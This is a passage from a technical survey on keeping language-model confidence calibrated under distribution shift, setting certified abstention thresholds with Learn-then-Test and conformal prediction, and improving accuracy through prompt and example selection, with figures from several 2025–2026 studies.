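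Zollo and colleagues found similar results. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and task, agreement with 100 further samples had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for token probabilities and 0.64 for stated confidence. Both studies used questions whose answers software can compare fairly easily. Müller and colleagues warn that agreement can fail when a model repeats the same mistake, when a question has several valid readings, or when the software groups answers wrongly.

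Hedna and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match its stated confidence to agreement among ten samples, but its calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.432. Repeated mistakes may explain this, because the questions included a set written to elicit common misconceptions, on which a small model might well give the same wrong answer ten times. It is therefore worth checking whether agreement predicts correctness on some labelled answers from the intended task before relying on it.

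### What happens under shift

The small decision models of Saeed and colleagues became less well calibrated under shift, but fine-tuning and temperature scaling helped. Averaged over nine shifted test sets, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.289. Fine-tuning on the four in-distribution tasks cut this to 0.126, and temperature scaling then cut it to 0.087. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.182, 0.126 and 0.078. The temperature was set using only in-distribution examples, so its benefit under shift was not guaranteed. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that such corrections generally do poorly under shift. Even after both steps, calibration error was 0.08 to 0.17 in new domains, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 on familiar data.

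Better calibration did not make the answers in the hardest domains usable. On the 77-option customer requests and the financial tweets, the smaller model's calibration error fell from 0.47 and 0.58 to about 0.11 on both. Its accuracy was still only 19% and 38%, so most of the improvement must have come from lower confidence. Of the 5% of answers in which the model was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong. These percentages are rough, because each test set had 500 items and so each group has only about 25 answers, but they are still far too high for a system that answers automatically when the model is confident.

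Saeed and colleagues' learned risk score ranked errors no better than the top option's probability. Across the shifted sets, both had an AUROC of about 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. Adding each input's distance from the reference data, which predicted errors poorly on its own, made the ranking slightly worse for the smaller model. This happened because they had trained the score on two practice shifts, from which it learned to treat distant inputs as usually wrong.

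Probes that read activations also lose accuracy on new data. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) trained simple probes on Gemma-3-4B's activations just before it began to answer, to predict whether the answer would be wrong. On medical questions, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.624 when they were tested on the collection they were trained on and 0.558 on other collections. For reading comprehension, it fell from 0.759 to 0.709. Probes trained on medical questions and tested on reading comprehension, or the reverse, did no better than chance.

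Training on several collections at once helped somewhat. A probe trained on eight medical collections reached 0.627 on the ninth, and using only 250 of its 2,560 inputs raised this to 0.689. Random sets of 250 inputs averaged 0.678, so most of the gain came from using fewer inputs rather than from selecting them carefully. A smaller probe is probably less able to learn the quirks of its training data. Some of the medical test sets contained only eight errors, so results for single collections are unreliable.

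If a model's wrong answers in one dataset tend to be long, a probe can learn to detect length and will then fail on a dataset where the pattern differs. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the word alone could reveal whether the word was accurate.

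The probes were trained on trivia questions and tested on two other datasets with three small models. The balanced probes beat conventional ones in five of the six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2B, AUROC rose from 0.654 to 0.745 on one dataset and from 0.541 to 0.653 on the other. On the original trivia questions, the conventional probes did better for two of the three models, as one would expect if they were using shortcuts. But the two kinds of probe also read activations at different positions in the text, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

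### Methods for keeping confidence calibrated

Four methods from 2026 are meant to keep confidence calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. The table lists each method's requirements and the calibration error under shift before and after applying it. The models, tasks and starting points differ, so the errors can't be compared between rows. None of the tests involved facts that had changed since the model was trained.

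| Method | Labels | Access | Cost per answer | Calibration error under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary agreement | None | Activations, or text only in one version | One response | Token probabilities to new method: other languages 0.135 to 0.076; other maths sets 0.101 to 0.095; other question sets 0.290 to 0.157 |
| CALIBER, 30B model | 30,000 maths problems with known answers | Weights | One response | Before to after training: GPQA 0.248 to 0.025; TriviaQA 0.298 to 0.111; SimpleQA 0.887 to 0.399 |
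| SECL | None for the updates | Weights and probabilities | 1.8 to 4.6 times the cost of stated confidence | Stated confidence before to after, four models on a changing stream: 0.170–0.256 to 0.050–0.110 |
| Early-uncertainty anchoring | Fine-tuning and validation examples | Weights | One response | Ordinary fine-tuning to new method: ARC-Challenge 0.183 to 0.093; SciQ 0.067 to 0.025; CommonsenseQA 0.254 to 0.125 |

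Binary agreement calibration gets much of the benefit of repeated sampling while using only two answers per practice question. The software records a 1 if the answers match and a 0 if they do not. A single match is very weak evidence, but pooling results from many questions gives a usable estimate. For example, if the answers match on 70 of 100 questions with token probabilities near 90%, then new answers with similar token probabilities should get a confidence of about 70%. The method fits a curve that converts the original score into a confidence and never falls as that score rises. Once the curve is fitted, the method needs only one response per question.

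The version in the table trains a classifier to predict matches from the model's activations, then uses separate practice questions to correct the classifier's output. Zollo and colleagues also tried correcting token probabilities directly. This gave a lower calibration error than the classifier on familiar data (0.069 against 0.083), but under the shift between the two maths sets its error was 0.140, worse than leaving the probabilities uncorrected. Their mathematical guarantee covers agreement, not correctness, and does not hold under shift. If there is enough compute, sampling 100 more answers to each question still does better, with an error of 0.045 on other languages.

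CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times. The target for its confidence before reasoning is the share of attempts that succeed, so if three of eight succeed, the target is 0.375 for all eight. The target for its confidence after reasoning is 1 if that attempt's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model earns a higher reward the closer each stated confidence is to its target. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, calibration error was higher on all three unfamiliar datasets at both model sizes, which is good evidence that it matters which target is used at which stage.

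They also compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods that state confidence only once. With the 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER had an error of 0.025 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while the best of these methods had 0.090. CALIBER's lead on TriviaQA was small, with an error of 0.111 against 0.119. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, one rival had a lower error than CALIBER (0.374 against 0.399), but CALIBER had the higher AUROC (0.673 against 0.599). With the 7-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's error on SimpleQA was 0.296, and the best rival's was 0.464. All of these SimpleQA errors are large. The larger model answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, and an average confidence of about 45% would produce an error of 0.399.

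SECL updates the model while it is in use. It starts from P(True), which alone had an error of 0.161 for the smallest Llama model, barely better than the 0.170 for stated confidence. A model that tends to rate any answer as true gives wrong answers a high P(True) too, so SECL also computes P(True) for alternative answers and scores the model's answer relative to them. If the model's answer gets 90% and three alternatives get 80% each, the relative score is a little above 25%. This adjustment lowered the error to 0.065.

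SECL monitors the model's output with a change detector similar to CUSUM, and when the detector finds a shift, SECL trains during a burst of 50 questions. The training adjusts small added matrices to move the model's stated confidence toward the relative score in limited steps. For example, if the stated confidence is 90% and the relative score is 30%, the target is 82.5%. The model trained on only 6% to 26% of the questions, and calibration error fell by 56% to 78%.

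Those figures depend on the order of the four subjects. When the order was reversed, the reductions were 16% to 60%. The ranking of errors also got worse on three of the four models, as measured by AUROC. After the updates, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.64, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for the relative scores that SECL learned from. A system that needs to pick out wrong answers would do better to use those scores directly, though this takes about six times as much computation as stated confidence. SECL also did not help Qwen2.5-3B, whose relative scores were worse than its stated confidence. Checking for this in advance requires labelled questions, although the updates do not.

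Early-uncertainty anchoring is applied during ordinary fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues observed that calibration is often best early in training, and that further training adds little accuracy but makes the model overconfident. They save a copy of the model when its calibration error on validation data is lowest, then continue training with two penalties. The first grows as the model's predictions move away from the saved copy's. The second discourages high confidence on examples that are not typical of their class, as measured from the copy's activations.

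The test used fairly mild shifts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy science questions and tested it on harder ones, on another science set and on common-sense questions, all multiple-choice. Calibration error fell by roughly half or more on each. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.6% on the harder science questions and changed by about a point or less on the others. The method only adds penalties to training, so it suits a team that already plans to fine-tune and has the labels.

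## Withholding answers to keep errors under a limit

A risk score ranks answers, but an operator still has to choose the threshold for withholding them. Withholding an answer, or abstaining, can mean telling the user that no reliable answer is available, or passing the input to a person or a more expensive system. Both options have drawbacks, so the right threshold depends on how those drawbacks compare with the harm of an error.

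### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, an error costs C_error, and deferring to someone else costs C_defer. If the answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × C_error on average. The system should therefore answer only if

p ≥ 1 − C_defer / C_error

If deferring a question to a reviewer costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $20, the model should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. The cost of deferring should include the reviewer's own mistakes. For example, if the reviewer's time costs $1 per question and the reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong, deferring costs an average of $1 + 0.05 × $20 = $2.

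The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If only 60% of the answers given 90% confidence are right, their average loss is 8, four times the loss from deferring. Models tend to become overconfident under distribution shift, so a fixed confidence threshold then allows too many errors.

Many operators set a limit on selective risk, the error rate among the inputs that the system answers, and try to keep coverage, the share of inputs it answers, as high as possible within that limit. A 10% limit on selective risk is looser than requiring every answer to be at least 90% likely to be right. Suppose a system gives 80 answers that are each 99% likely to be right and 20 that are each 60% likely to be right. It will make about 8.8 errors in 100 answers, which is within the limit, although a 90% minimum for each answer would have excluded the last 20. A limit on selective risk also does not require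 calibrated confidence. Any score that ranks answers reasonably well will do, because operators can use labelled examples to estimate the error rate at each threshold.

### Certifying a threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to try several on a labelled sample and keep the most permissive one whose error rate is below the limit. This tends to select a threshold that was lucky on that sample. Learn-then-Test, a procedure that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits the effect of luck. Saeed and colleagues applied it to their small decision models as follows:

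1. Choose the limit α and the acceptable chance δ of certifying a threshold that exceeds it. They set δ to 10%, which corresponds to 90% confidence.
2. Collect labelled examples that played no part in training the model, and split them into two halves.
3. On the first half, fit the risk score and propose up to eight thresholds. Each is the most permissive threshold whose error rate on that half is at most a given multiple of α, from 0.2 to 1.1.
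4. Put the thresholds in order from strictest to most permissive.
5. On the second half, count how many inputs the strictest threshold would answer and how many of those answers are wrong. From these counts, compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The threshold passes if the bound is below α.
6. Test the next threshold in the same way, and stop at the first failure. Use the last threshold that passed, or abstain on everything if none did.

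Because the order is fixed, the procedure has at most a δ chance of ending with a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. This can happen only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test by luck.

The upper bound in step 5 is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For e errors among n answers, it is the highest error rate at which e or fewer errors would still have a probability of δ. With no errors, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). At 90% confidence, certifying a 10% limit takes 22 answers without an error, and certifying a 5% limit takes 45. One error raises these numbers to 38 and 77, and two errors to 52 and 105. If 8% of the answers are wrong, it takes roughly 400 answers to certify that the true error rate is below 10%.

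Only answered items in the second half count. If the model answers 40% of inputs at a given threshold, getting 22 answers requires 55 labelled examples in that half and 110 in total.

### Conformal prediction and why shift breaks it

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and aims to include the right one in a chosen share of sets, 1 − α, such as 90%. For each of n labelled calibration examples, the software computes a score, often 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every option whose score is no higher than the threshold. With 99 examples and α at 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, each set contains every option the model gives at least 30% probability.

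The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. This holds even for a bad model, though its sets need to be larger. Under shift, the new inputs may be harder than the calibration examples. Their scores then tend to rank near the top, and the sets miss the right answer more than 10% of the time. Learn-then-Test relies on the same assumption.

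Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, which is different from the share of inputs that a system answers. Coverage in this sense does not limit selective risk. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer, as intended, and that the system answers only the 500 inputs whose sets have a single option. If all 100 sets that miss the right answer are among those 500, the selective risk is 20%.

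*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of shift on 16 open models by calibrating on exam questions from one subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had pairs in which well under 90% of the prediction sets contained the right answer. For several models, the share was below 90% in more than half of the pairs.

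Their remedy gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. It needs a batch of new prompts but no answers to them. The software converts the old and new prompts into embeddings and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The weight of calibration example i is

w_i = (P(new | x_i) / P(old | x_i)) × (number of old prompts / number of new prompts)

If half the calibration questions are about law and half about medicine, but 90% of the new questions are about medicine, each medical question gets a weight of about 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each legal question about 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The software divides each weight by (w_1 + … + w_n + λ) to get that question's share, where λ is a safety margin that Lin and colleagues set to the largest weight. It then adds up the shares from the lowest score to the highest and sets the threshold at the score where the total reaches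 1 − α. The total leaves out λ's share, which raises the threshold. If λ's share is larger than α, the total never reaches 1 − α and every set contains all the options. With equal weights, the method is the same as standard conformal prediction.

For all 16 models, weighting raised the median share of sets that contained the right answer, with the largest gains where the standard method had fallen furthest short. It also made the sets modestly larger. Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound on this share of 1 − α minus a term that depends on how differently the scores behave in the old and new domains. Nobody can measure that term without labels from the new domain, so the method does not guarantee 90%.

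The method works best when similar prompts are about equally hard for the model in both domains and enough of the old examples resemble the new ones. The effective sample size, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², is a check on the second condition. For 100 medical and 100 legal questions with the weights above, it is about 122. If a few examples have most of the weight, the effective sample size becomes very small and the sets grow. The first condition fails when a fact has changed, because similar prompts are then no longer equally hard. Lin and colleagues leave tests on outdated knowledge to future work.

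### Certified thresholds on shifted data

Saeed and colleagues compared several rules for abstaining at a 10% limit. They fine-tuned each model three times and tested it on nine shifted test sets, which gives 27 tests per rule. For the first and third rows of the table, they set the thresholds by applying Learn-then-Test to in-distribution examples pooled with examples from two practice shifts. The fourth row uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on in-distribution examples and the other on the practice shifts. Each cell gives the result for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then the result for the 4-billion-parameter model.

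| Rule | Inputs answered | Errors among answers | Tests over the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top option's probability | 43% / 56% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| Conformal set with a single option | 54% / 74% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |
| Learned risk score | 38% / 56% | 6.4% / 4.8% | 5 / 3 |
| Learned risk score, stricter of two thresholds | 35% / 52% | 5.2% / 3.6% | 3 / 2 |

On the smaller model, the learned score did much better than the top option's probability, although the two ranked errors about equally well within each test set. The difference must therefore come from where a single threshold falls in different test sets. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a probability threshold does not transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options. The learned score takes the number of options into account.

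The learned score's advantage may not extend to other models. With Phi-4-mini, which was not fine-tuned, using the top option's probability to decide when to withhold answers kept errors within the limit in all nine tests, and the model answered 49% of inputs. With the learned score, errors exceeded the limit in two tests, and the model answered 48%.

The averages also hide large differences between test sets, and a set on which a rule answered nothing counts as having no errors. In simulated streams of inputs, the smaller model with the learned score answered none of the bank customers' requests or financial tweets. It answered 89% of news items after their mix of subjects had become very uneven, and 7% of those answers were wrong. It answered 18% of exam questions, and 27% of those answers were wrong. The larger model answered two-thirds of the exam questions and got 16% of those wrong.

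Saeed and colleagues then switched to the stricter of the two thresholds whenever a shift detector raised an alarm. On exam questions, the share of streams that exceeded the limit fell from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, and from 100% to 84% with the larger one. A stricter threshold helps only if the remaining answers are more likely to be correct, and the switch made results worse for the smaller model on customer requests that often fitted no listed intent. The model answered 5% of these requests instead of 14%, and the share of streams over the limit rose from 20% to 38%.

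Using the stricter threshold for every input, without waiting for an alarm, resulted in the fewest tests with errors over the limit in the main comparison. Saeed and colleagues found this only when they reanalysed their results, and they say it needs confirmation on other shifts.

With a 5% error limit and thresholds certified only on in-distribution data, the smaller model answered 0% of shifted inputs and the larger one about 1%. Each second half had 400 labelled examples, but a threshold that lets the model answer 60 to 350 of them can pass only if no more than about 2% or 3% of those answers are wrong. In one run, the strictest threshold failed and ended the procedure, although later ones would have passed. Adding the practice shifts brought the total to 700 examples. With the learned score, the smaller model then answered 20% of shifted inputs and the larger one 50%, but they exceeded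 the 5% limit in four and seven of the 27 tests, respectively.

### When the questions, the prompt or the serving settings change

A certified threshold can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if every question is of a familiar kind. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold to limit the error rate to 10% on school science questions, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones. When they tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama-3.1-8B. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty reduced both figures to zero.

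In that test, "hard" meant that the model had low confidence, so the researchers had partly built the result into the definition. They repeated the test using another model's confidence to measure difficulty. The single threshold still failed in 31% and 36% of trials, and the separate thresholds failed in 2%.

Shift does not explain all of this failure rate. Even when the mix stayed the same, the single threshold exceeded the limit in about 10% of trials, twice the 5% that Salem and colleagues allowed. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but a small set should make a Clopper–Pearson bound more conservative. A likelier cause is that they tested 100 thresholds and chose the most permissive one that passed, without testing them in the fixed order used in Learn-then-Test. The test sets were also small, so some measured error rates would have exceeded the 10% limit by chance.

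Separate thresholds need more labels because each group needs its own answered examples. If an operator wants 95% confidence that five groups all meet a 10% limit, a simple correction divides the 5% risk of failure among them, so each group needs 44 answered items without an error, compared with 29 for a single threshold. Salem and colleagues' full method, which uses this correction, had no failures with Qwen or Llama when the mix stayed the same, but Qwen answered 48% of questions instead of 85%.

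Changing only the prompt can have a larger effect than changing the questions. With Qwen3-4B and the original prompt template, the system answered 87% of the science questions, and 7.3% of its answers were wrong. A more formally worded template made little difference. When Salem and colleagues switched to a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old threshold, the error rate among answers rose to 20.3%. Setting a new threshold on examples with that template lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but also reduced the share of questions answered from 67% to 36%. The researchers explain that the reasoning template makes the model less confident, even on questions it answers correctly. That would account for the drop in answers, but the higher error rate means that a larger share of the model's confident answers were wrong.

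They recommend setting a new threshold after every change of template, which they estimate takes a few hundred labelled examples. They found a similar number when they tested moving to a new subject area. With a threshold set on a harder, mixed-subject exam, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of the science questions and the other two models answered none. When the threshold was set using only labelled science questions, Llama answered no questions with 25 labels, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

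Conformal sets can also miss their target when serving settings change after calibration. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on a hard multiple-choice exam, varying the temperature and the quantization (storing weights with fewer bits to save memory). The target was for 90% of conformal sets to contain the right answer. When the settings matched those used for calibration, 90.2% did. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9%, and it was 50.8% for the worst mismatch.

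The settings in use for this result included a temperature of 0.5, which makes probabilities more extreme. Suppose the right answer is a model's second choice, with a probability of 20% at a temperature of 1. Its probability would be 33% at a temperature of 2 but only 6% at 0.5. A rule calibrated at a temperature of 2 to include every option above 30% would therefore drop the right answer at 0.5.

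Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or quantization alone is enough to cause a shortfall. However, the averages they give for this include calibration runs that differ in both settings, so they don't isolate the effect of either one. Their remedy is to calibrate under each combination of settings and use the most inclusive threshold. This restored the 90% target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. A team that controls its own settings can avoid the larger sets by recalibrating whenever it changes those settings.

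### After the model has been updated

Further training changes the probabilities used to compute the scores, so thresholds set for the old model no longer have a guarantee. Saeed and colleagues trained their decision models further on new tasks and tried to certify a new threshold for each task on 160 labelled examples. On customer requests that often fitted no listed intent, the models answered 45% and 67% of inputs with about 4% errors. On the bank's 77 kinds of request, accuracy rose to 56% for the smaller model and 68% for the larger one, but no threshold passed, so the systems still answered nothing. On financial tweets, thresholds passed, but the models answered only 1% and 7% of inputs, with error rates of 40% and 27% based on about five and 22 answers.

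Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, studied models trained on several subject areas in turn. They kept 1,000 calibration questions from each area. For each question, they sampled several answers from the final model, grouped similar ones, and based the conformal score on how often the correct answer appeared. These samples are valid only for the model that produced them, so the operator can reuse the questions and correct answers but has to generate new samples after every round of training.

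The method also allows for a change in the mix of subjects. It assigns each new question to the subject with the most similar embedding, then corrects the subject counts using the error rates measured on calibration questions. Suppose it labels 90% of history questions correctly but also labels 20% of sports questions as history. If it labels 620 of 1,000 new questions as history, the true number h satisfies 0.9h + 0.2(1,000 − h) = 620, so h is 600. The method then weights the calibration questions to match this mix.

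On trivia questions, the estimated number for each subject was within 11% of the true one. When a hard subject dominated the test, too few sets contained the right answer without the weights, but using them brought the share close to the target. The method assumes that questions within each subject stay the same, so it cannot correct for facts that have changed.

It can also refuse to answer when the sampled answers disagree widely. Even so, a high target produced sets of answers that would be too large to be of much use to most people. With a balanced mix of subjects, the average set contained about eight answers at a 95% target, 3.4 at 90% and 1.6 at 75%.

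### When the model itself declines

A model can also abstain by replying that it does not know or that the question lacks necessary information. This needs no threshold or access to probabilities, but the operator cannot set an error limit. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets. These include questions with no known answer, missing details or false premises, and questions for which a model's information is out of date. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions.

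A likely reason is that such training usually rewards correct final answers and gives a refusal no more credit than an error. Under the cost rule, the minimum probability for answering is then zero, so the model should always guess. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) made models abstain more often but did not solve the problem.

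Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

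These rates differ from selective risk because they leave out the questions the model gets right. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the remaining questions and the other on 4%, 28% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with fewer than 3% of the second's. The rates also do not penalise needless refusals, so a model that declined every question would score 0%. Operators comparing models should therefore look at accuracy as well.

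### What abstention leaves undone

Even a well-chosen threshold works only if the score changes when an answer is likely to be wrong. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, so that every possible answer was wrong, the smaller model with the learned score still answered 64% of the time and the larger one 83%.

Requests that a model declines still need answers. A service that receives 10,000 requests a day and answers 38% of them leaves 6,200 for someone else. A stricter threshold would lower the error rate but increase that number. To answer more requests within the same error limit, the model has to get more of them right, which may take better instructions, current documents or further training.

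## Changing the prompt and its examples

Changing the prompt is the quickest way to get more answers right, because it leaves the weights alone and takes effect with the next request. An instruction usually fixes format errors, such as writing a sentence where the software expects a single letter. An instruction can also define the task. A bank may send "Where is my new card?" to one team and "How long do new cards take?" to another, and the model cannot apply that rule until someone writes it down or supplies examples of it. A prompt can also change which of several facts in the weights the model uses. But it cannot supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the prompt, such as the details of a phone released in September when the training data ended in January.

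### Instructions and dates

Hossain and colleagues use the term "parametric temporal conflict" for cases where a model scores a former office-holder's name above the current one unless the question includes a date. They call it parametric because both names are stored in the model's parameters, or weights. The older name may score higher because it appeared in more of the training text, though they tested this only indirectly. Such conflicts are uncommon. They made up about 2% of the cases in which the older name scored higher in the smallest model (101 conflicts) and about 13% in Llama-3.1-8B (596, the most of any model).

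Starting the question with a year recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts, while an instruction to answer with the current fact recovered it in only 15% to 42%. This comparison favours the dated question for two reasons. The researchers had used a dated question to identify the conflicts, so another one was likely to work too. The benchmark also covers successive changes from 2010 to 2024, so the "newer" name may itself be out of date, in which case it is not the right answer to a request for the current fact.

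These percentages come from comparing the probabilities the models assigned to two supplied names. When the models wrote their own answers to 32 to 87 conflicts each, they gave the newer name only 1% to 15% of the time for the dated question and 0% to 21% for the plain one. Many replies named nobody. For example, one stated that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President. The models had no instruction training, so a chat model may well do better, but the experiment does not show that adding a date would correct most outdated answers in practice.

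To add a date only to questions with a conflict, an operator would need a way to detect the conflicts. Hossain and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' activations to do this, but its AUROC on new subjects was only 0.47 to 0.66. An operator would therefore have to add a date to every question. On control questions without a conflict, adding the date changed the model's preferred name in 2% to 7% of cases.

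A date in the prompt can also affect tasks unrelated to time. The chat templates of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss insert the current date automatically, as do some API providers. *Dating the Model* (2026) examined how such a line affects multiple-choice questions, maths, coding and translation. According to *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, changing only the date moved scores on time-independent tests by up to 14 points. The same paper notes that stating the date and the model's training cutoff has mostly brought small gains.

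Including a date in a prompt can help a model give newer facts, but including old text can have the opposite effect. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that outdated passages often made models return to older facts, even when the models could give newer ones without the passage. Instructions and examples that contain facts therefore need updating too.

### Worked examples from the new domain

A worked example is an input with its correct answer, placed in the prompt before the new input. Examples show which answers are allowed, how long they should be and where the boundaries between categories lie. Some also contain useful facts. Researchers call the use of such examples in-context learning, although the model's weights do not change.

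The simplest method picks examples at random from a labelled pool. Another method searches the pool for examples that resemble each new question. BM25, a standard search method, ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. But a similar example does not always help. *Dynamic Uncertainty Ranking* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which GPT-4 answered correctly with two retrieved examples and wrongly with three.

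Their method learns from GPT-4's answers which examples to prefer:

1. Divide the labelled questions into a pool of 1,000 examples and 200 practice questions.
2. For each practice question, use BM25 to find 20 candidates in the pool, and rank them with a small trainable layer on top of BERT, an older language model whose weights stay fixed.
3. Have GPT-4 answer the question with no examples, then with the top-ranked one, the top two and so on, up to five.
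4. After each answer, raise the score of the example just added if the answer is right, and lower it if the answer is wrong.
5. If an added example turns a right answer into a wrong one, raise the minimum score that examples need in later training. This reduces the number of calls to GPT-4.

The trained ranker then picks five examples for each new question. Averaged over five datasets, GPT-4 scored 56.3% with no examples, 64.7% with random ones, 73.2% with those chosen by BM25, an ordinary word search, and 76.2% with those chosen by the trained ranker. The best rival method, in which a GPT model reordered BM25's results, reached 73.4%. BM25 alone therefore achieved about 17 of the 20 points gained over using no examples.

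The learned ranking helped more on questions that GPT-4 had got wrong without examples, which Yu and colleagues treat as rare knowledge. It scored 54.0% on these, compared with 48.0% for the next-best method, 46.1% for BM25 and 29.2% for random examples. Random examples seldom contain the missing fact, so the rise from zero to 29% probably came mostly from showing GPT-4 the expected labels and format. The learned ranking's 6-point lead over the next-best method is better evidence that the choice of examples matters. The method cannot help when neither GPT-4's weights nor the example pool contains the relevant knowledge.

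A few well-chosen examples can be enough. In *DICE* (2025), AI agents did as well with three selected examples as with six random ones. Yu and colleagues used BM25 to select examples from a labelled pool of only 50, which raised accuracy on tweets about climate change from 46.3% to 82.6%. More examples are not always better, since accuracy on one set of general-knowledge questions did not rise steadily as they added random ones.

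Using the same examples for every question makes the prompt easier to test. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025) compared a method for choosing fixed examples with picking the nearest examples for each question. On four of five datasets, accuracy varied less between parts of the test set with the fixed examples.

Under domain shift, the examples should come from the new domain. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) explains that a correctly labelled example can still lower accuracy if its input differs from those the model will receive. The model may treat an incidental pattern in the examples as part of the task. For instance, if every complaint in the examples is long and formal, the model may misread a short, casual one.

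### Tuning a prompt for inputs without labels

Software can also search for a better instruction. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an early method, gives a language model some inputs with correct answers and asks it to propose instructions that would produce those answers. APE then keeps the instruction that scores best on other labelled examples.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, found that a prompt tuned on one group of inputs can fit that group too closely. They used APE with GPT-3.5 to tune a prompt on Yelp reviews. Its accuracy on reviews from the shopping site Flipkart was 78.4%, compared with 85.1% for a prompt tuned on Flipkart reviews. They found no large gaps in tests of dialogue or of whether one sentence implies another. A prompt tuned on OpenbookQA, a varied set of science questions, even scored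 higher on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, than a prompt tuned on SocialIQA itself (79.9% compared with 75.6%).

Optimized prompts can still overfit with newer models. Nuengsigkapian (2025) abandoned an automatic prompt optimizer in *HiFi-RAG* because the optimized prompts fitted the validation questions and did not generalize.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Generalized Prompt Optimization, uses unlabelled inputs from the new group. A language model first writes several prompts from different parts of the labelled data. The method then labels the new inputs with each prompt and keeps only those that get the same label from enough of the prompts. Finally, APE tunes a new prompt on an equal mix of the original examples and the newly labelled ones.

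The table gives results on the new group for a single prompt. The first two rows show accuracy, and the third shows F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. DROP is a reading test that includes arithmetic.

| Original group and new group | APE on original group | APE with unlabelled new inputs | Generalized Prompt Optimization | APE with correct labels for new group | Written by a person |
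|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp to Flipkart | 78.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| SocialIQA to OpenbookQA | 71.2 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 60.0 |
| DROP: numerical to text answers | 20.1 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 | 37.1 |

In the first two rows, most of the gain came from including the new inputs, and the model's own labels added only 0.2 and 1.2 points. The labels helped more on Flipkart when several final prompts voted on each answer. Accuracy then rose to 84.5%, compared with 80.7% for unlabelled inputs alone. On DROP, a human-written prompt did better than any automatic method that lacked correct labels for the new group.

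Label accuracy explains much of this difference. Requiring the prompts to agree raised it from 81.9% to 94.2% on Flipkart and from 69.8% to 84.3% on OpenbookQA, but only from 3.6% to 3.7% on DROP's text answers. The DROP prompts all came from questions with numerical answers, so they probably shared mistakes. Requiring agreement cannot filter out shared mistakes, and APE then favours prompts that reproduce them. When Li and colleagues deliberately made 50% or 90% of the labels wrong, performance on the new group generally fell.

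### Accumulating rules from past inputs

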